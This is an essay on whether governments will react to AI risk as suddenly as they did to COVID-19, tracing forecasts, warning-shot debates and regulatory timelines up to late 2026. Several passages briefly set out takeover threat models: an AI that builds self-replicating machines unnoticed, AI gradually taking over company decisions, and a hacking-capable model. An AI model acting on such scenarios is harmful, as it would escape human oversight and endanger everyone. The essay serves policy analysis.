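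Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast in 2024 in "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He recalls despairing in early March 2020, when all he could do was buy masks and bet against the stock market. The response was "late, crude, blunt", but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 percent of GDP. Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to become afraid of AI around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system hacked critical systems or helped novices make biological weapons. He thought the government would be running a national AI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merged into it more or less voluntarily.

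The reaction to his other precedent, the atomic bomb, was much slower. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter in 1939, but the committee that followed achieved little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, more than two years after the letter.

The reaction that Aschenbrenner predicts is very different from a lockdown. Its main purpose would be to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before China does. He thinks the work would also be safer under a government, which could slow down at a dangerous moment when competing companies could not. But alarm can start a race. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, the United States greatly increased its spending on science and education to catch up. A sudden reaction to AI could bring the danger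 closer, whereas even a late or overly costly lockdown was unlikely to spread the virus faster.

A more optimistic view is that governments will regulate AI by default, without needing a last-minute panic. One supporter argued in late 2023 that the reaction had already begun. President Biden had issued an order on AI safety, the United Kingdom had hosted a summit, Congress had held hearings, and leading scientists had signed a statement about the risk of extinction, all while AI was still fairly harmless. The writer put the chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception by powerful models before 2035 at 60 to 90 percent, and worried more about hasty rules than about neglect. The writer's cautionary example was a 1998 US copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even when nobody infringed any copyright.

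Biden's order, which was part of that evidence, lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Governments had noticed AI early, as the optimist said, but in the United States the early reaction was easy to undo.

Even a strong reaction might not help for long if it came late. A commenter on the 2020 post argued that by the time governments panicked, AI might need only ten or a hundred times more computing power to become superintelligent. Developers could close much of that gap with better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not stop. The commenter therefore expected such limits to be useful for several years at most. Lockdowns also worked only for a limited time, but vaccines were being developed, and it is unclear what the equivalent for AI would be.

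### Why the reaction might not come

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res, argued that COVID-19 had been one and that governments had failed to act on it.

In early 2021 Soares advised people to treat biological risk as practice for AI. One test was whether governments would ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or more contagious to study them. Soares thought this should be far easier than restricting AI, because only a few researchers wanted to do the work, public money often paid for it, and a pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by October 2022 governments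 had not banned the research. Soares argued that anyone who expects governments to behave sensibly after an AI warning shot has to explain why they would listen to good advice so much more than they did after the pandemic.

In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The order came more than five years after WHO's declaration, whereas the lockdowns had taken weeks. This delay supports Soares's point that a government can react very strongly to an emergency and still be slow to prevent the next one.

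AI companies may also lack the selfish reason people had to stay at home in March 2020. A company that stops work on a dangerous model bears the whole loss but gets only part of the benefit. If six companies contributed equally to a danger and one stopped, the danger would fall by at most a sixth, and by less if the other five took over its customers and staff. So the fear that kept people at home before any government order might do little to slow AI companies.

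Governments have stronger selfish reasons to act than companies do. The 2020 post quotes the philosopher William MacAskill as saying that the United States should be willing to pay trillions of dollars to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even if it cared only about its own citizens. For a population of 300 million, a one-point reduction is worth three million lives. At $10 million each, roughly the figure American agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, that comes to $30 trillion. But a government has this reason to act only if it believes the risk is real, and in early 2020 many governments were slow to believe in a danger that was much easier to check.

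### Replies to Soares

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that COVID-19 was only one example and that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He therefore saw some hope, perhaps 10 percent, that governments would handle AI sensibly. He suggested looking for problems that seemed harder than COVID-19 but that governments had handled, such as the year 2000 computer bug. Others added the response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War, and the tracking of asteroids.

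These examples show that governments can act strongly, sometimes before any harm occurs, but they don't match AI very closely. Everyone knew when the year 2000 bug would take effect, and programmers knew how to fix it. The US government moved quickly after 11 September, but nearly 3,000 people had already died. Nobody knows when an AI disaster would happen or has a proven way to prevent it, and acting only afterwards may be too late. Soares's defenders also replied that he had never claimed governments fail at everything. He had argued that AI is harder than any of these problems, and that the pandemic was the closest test anyone was likely to get.

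Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that things are "easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". His examples were chemical weapons, which are of little use in modern warfare; ozone-damaging chemicals, which had good substitutes; and human cloning. By this rule, AI would be very hard to ban.

The lockdowns are a partial exception, since governments banned things nearly everyone wanted to do, such as going to work and meeting friends. People accepted this for a few months, and the bans mostly ended when the immediate danger fell. A pause in AI development might be possible on similar terms, but its supporters would have to maintain it against growing commercial pressure and without a visible death count.

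Some of Soares's critics thought he had looked for a reaction in the wrong place. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and Rohin Shah wrote that they had never expected warning shots to work mainly through governments. They hoped that a clear demonstration would lead AI companies to take the risk more seriously and put more work into alignment. Two other commenters tried to estimate the whole chain of events:

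| Step | Thomas Larsen | elifland |
|---|---|---|
| A warning shot happens | under 10% | 75% |
| People react in a useful way | 80% | 18% (a good plan, 50%, and the influence to carry it out, 35%) |
| The reaction prevents disaster | 70% | 5% |
| All three | under 6% | 0.7% |

Both wrote their figures quickly, so the totals mean little. Their disagreement about every step is more informative. Larsen thought a warning shot was unlikely but would be very useful if it came, because AI companies would move many of their staff to safety work. The commenter elifland thought one was quite likely, since the event would only have to frighten people and need not resemble the real danger. But elifland doubted that it would change the outcome.

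### When the comparison with COVID-19 applies

Kulveit and technicalities (2022), in *Hinges and crises*, avoid a general verdict and ask which kinds of AI crisis would resemble the pandemic. They list four conditions under which its lessons could carry over:

- The crisis unfolds over weeks or years, rather than seconds or hours.
- Governments have some role in it.
- The risk is at least partly visible.
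- The general population is engaged in some way.

Donald Hobson, a commenter, described a crisis that meets almost none of them. A researcher has an idea and writes some code, which runs on a rented computer cluster. The only other outward sign is some unremarkable activity in a biology laboratory, so governments would have nothing to react to until the AI had built self-replicating machines and everyone died or woke up in a utopia.

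Kulveit gave this story less weight than Hobson did, and noted that the largest advances in AI had come from big teams that spent millions of dollars and knew they were doing something important. He offered several slower scenarios. In one, AI gradually takes over decisions inside companies. In another, systems built for persuasion destabilise politics. In a third, an AI system built for cybersecurity causes a major disaster, and the world reacts.

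By late 2026 AI met Kulveit's conditions fairly well. It had been improving visibly for years, and governments had begun to respond. The public was also involved. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the White House called a meeting of AI executives in September to address Americans' fears about the technology, and data centres were facing local opposition from supporters of both parties. A sudden crisis could still come later, and a gradual beginning could still end the way Hobson described.

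Meeting the conditions makes a reaction possible but does not determine what it will be. Kulveit and technicalities point out that in a crisis, policies that nobody would have considered can suddenly become realistic, as border closures and stay-at-home orders did in 2020. Which ones governments choose may depend on who has already written a proposal and has experts ready to advise. In March 2020 the most prominent example was Wuhan's lockdown, and most of the world adopted some version of it. If something similar happens with AI, much of the useful work will have to be done before people become alarmed, while few are interested in it.

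### The dispute over Shumer's essay

The comparison with early 2020 reached a much larger audience in February 2026. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), who runs an AI company, asked readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, and how the world had changed three weeks later. He thought AI was now in the same "this seems overblown" phase, and that the change would be much bigger than in 2020.

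His evidence came mostly from his own work. He could describe an app in plain English, leave the computer for four hours and come back to a finished product that the AI had built and tested. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience within one to five years. He advised practising with AI for an hour a day and building up savings.

In *AI Is Not Covid*, Coogan objected to the mathematics of the comparison. Infections follow an S-shaped curve because a virus eventually runs out of people to infect, whereas AI still has much room to grow. But he expected people to experience AI's growth as a series of smaller S-curves, with bottlenecks that give them time to adjust. He also thought AI would affect people less evenly than COVID-19, which anyone could catch. Surgeons, for example, would be less affected because patients will still want a human to operate.

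The shape of the curve is a weak objection, since the virus was nowhere near running out of people to infect in March 2020, when governments had to decide. AI's uneven effects matter more for predicting a reaction. In 2020 almost everyone had a personal reason to be afraid in the same few weeks. If AI affects programmers this year, accountants next year and surgeons much later, most voters may never be alarmed at the same time.

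Chilson and Frazier (2026) argued in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing* that comparing AI with a disease that killed millions makes people panic and pressures legislators to clamp down on a technology that gives ordinary people new abilities. They wrote that panicked behaviour was unwise even in the pandemic. Shumer said afterwards that he had not meant to scare anyone. Chilson and Frazier's criticism is more about the comparison's effects than its accuracy, and it assumes that alarm about AI can move legislators, which Soares doubted.

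All three pieces are mainly about what AI will do to people's working lives. The world changed in three weeks in 2020 mostly because of the official and voluntary response to the virus, since only a small share of people had caught it. Shumer predicted that AI itself would cause the upheaval. Even if he is right, governments may not react to AI as suddenly as they did to COVID-19.

### From ChatGPT to the first rules

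The record since 2022 allows a more direct test, provided each reaction time has a stated start and end. The table counts from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For most people, this was the first visible sign of how capable AI had become.

| Action | Date | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI safety | 30 October 2023 | 11 |
| First AI safety institute, in the United Kingdom | 2 November 2023 | 11 |
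| EU AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, original date | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, new date | 2 December 2027 | 60 |

Biden's order required the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The British institute tests models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. Both reactions came far more slowly than the lockdowns, even though neither restricted ordinary life and each needed only one government's decision.

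The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, although the Act looks slow in the table. Measured from ChatGPT's release, the proposal has a negative reaction time, like Singapore's early distancing measures in 2020. Lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, because the original draft hardly covered them. Since the EU had started early, they could amend an existing draft, which is usually quicker than writing a new law.

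The measured response time also depends on which date counts as the end. The same law's duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The response took 20 months if measured to when the law took force, but five years if measured to when most of these duties apply.

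At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, AI time horizons would have grown about sevenfold in the 20 months between ChatGPT and the AI Act. At the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month postponement alone.

### From Mythos to December 2026

A better candidate for an AI alarm came in early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release to the public, and so restricted its own product before any government acted, as Hubinger and Shah had hoped companies would.

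| Action | Weeks since Mythos | What it asked of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2 June | 8 | Let the government examine new models before wider release |
| White House accord, 29 September | 25 | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee to review the results |
| UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework, 23 November | 33 | Nothing yet |

The US order marked a sharp change for an administration that had mostly left AI companies alone. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that Mythos had partly inspired an earlier draft that Trump had recently backed away from. Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, according to Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, writes that the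 White House had invited AI executives to the signing before abruptly postponing it. Trump signed a text nearly identical to the leaked draft less than two weeks after the leak.

One of the few changes weakened the order considerably. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and the final version gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, and the order forbids officials to make the arrangement a compulsory licence, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details.

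Eight weeks is almost exactly how long the United Kingdom took to lock down after WHO's declaration. It is also only about half the time AI time horizons take to double, although hacking ability may grow at a different pace. A demonstration of what a model could do was enough to make the government act before any disaster, which counts against the prediction that governments will ignore AI until it causes great harm.

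But a request to share models for 30 days is more like travel advice than a lockdown. If only a binding federal restriction counts as a reaction, the United States had still not reacted to Mythos by December 2026. The June order came eight weeks after Mythos, but 42 months after ChatGPT, if that is taken as the start.

The September accord did not make the rules compulsory either. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. The text leaves open whether its steps should one day become law, so it may be the kind of ready-made proposal that a government adopts after a larger shock. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the event that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

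Aschenbrenner's forecast has come partly true. A model's hacking ability changed policy in Washington in 2026, roughly when he expected alarm to spread. But the leading companies were still separate competitors, and the government had not taken over their work. His forecast for the national project runs to 2028, so it could still come true.

International action has been slower. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for global oversight of AI based on the UN Charter at the British summit in November 2023 (UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight*, 2023). The UN has since set up a scientific panel, which warned in June 2026 that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt" (UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). In July, the UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It had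 planned both the panel and the dialogue before Mythos, so neither is a reaction to it.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He had first asked for global oversight three years earlier, at the British summit. Governments took 28 months to agree on the ozone treaty after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, so a framework within 12 months would be very quick by the usual standard of diplomacy. AI time horizons would grow about tenfold in those 12 months at the current rate.
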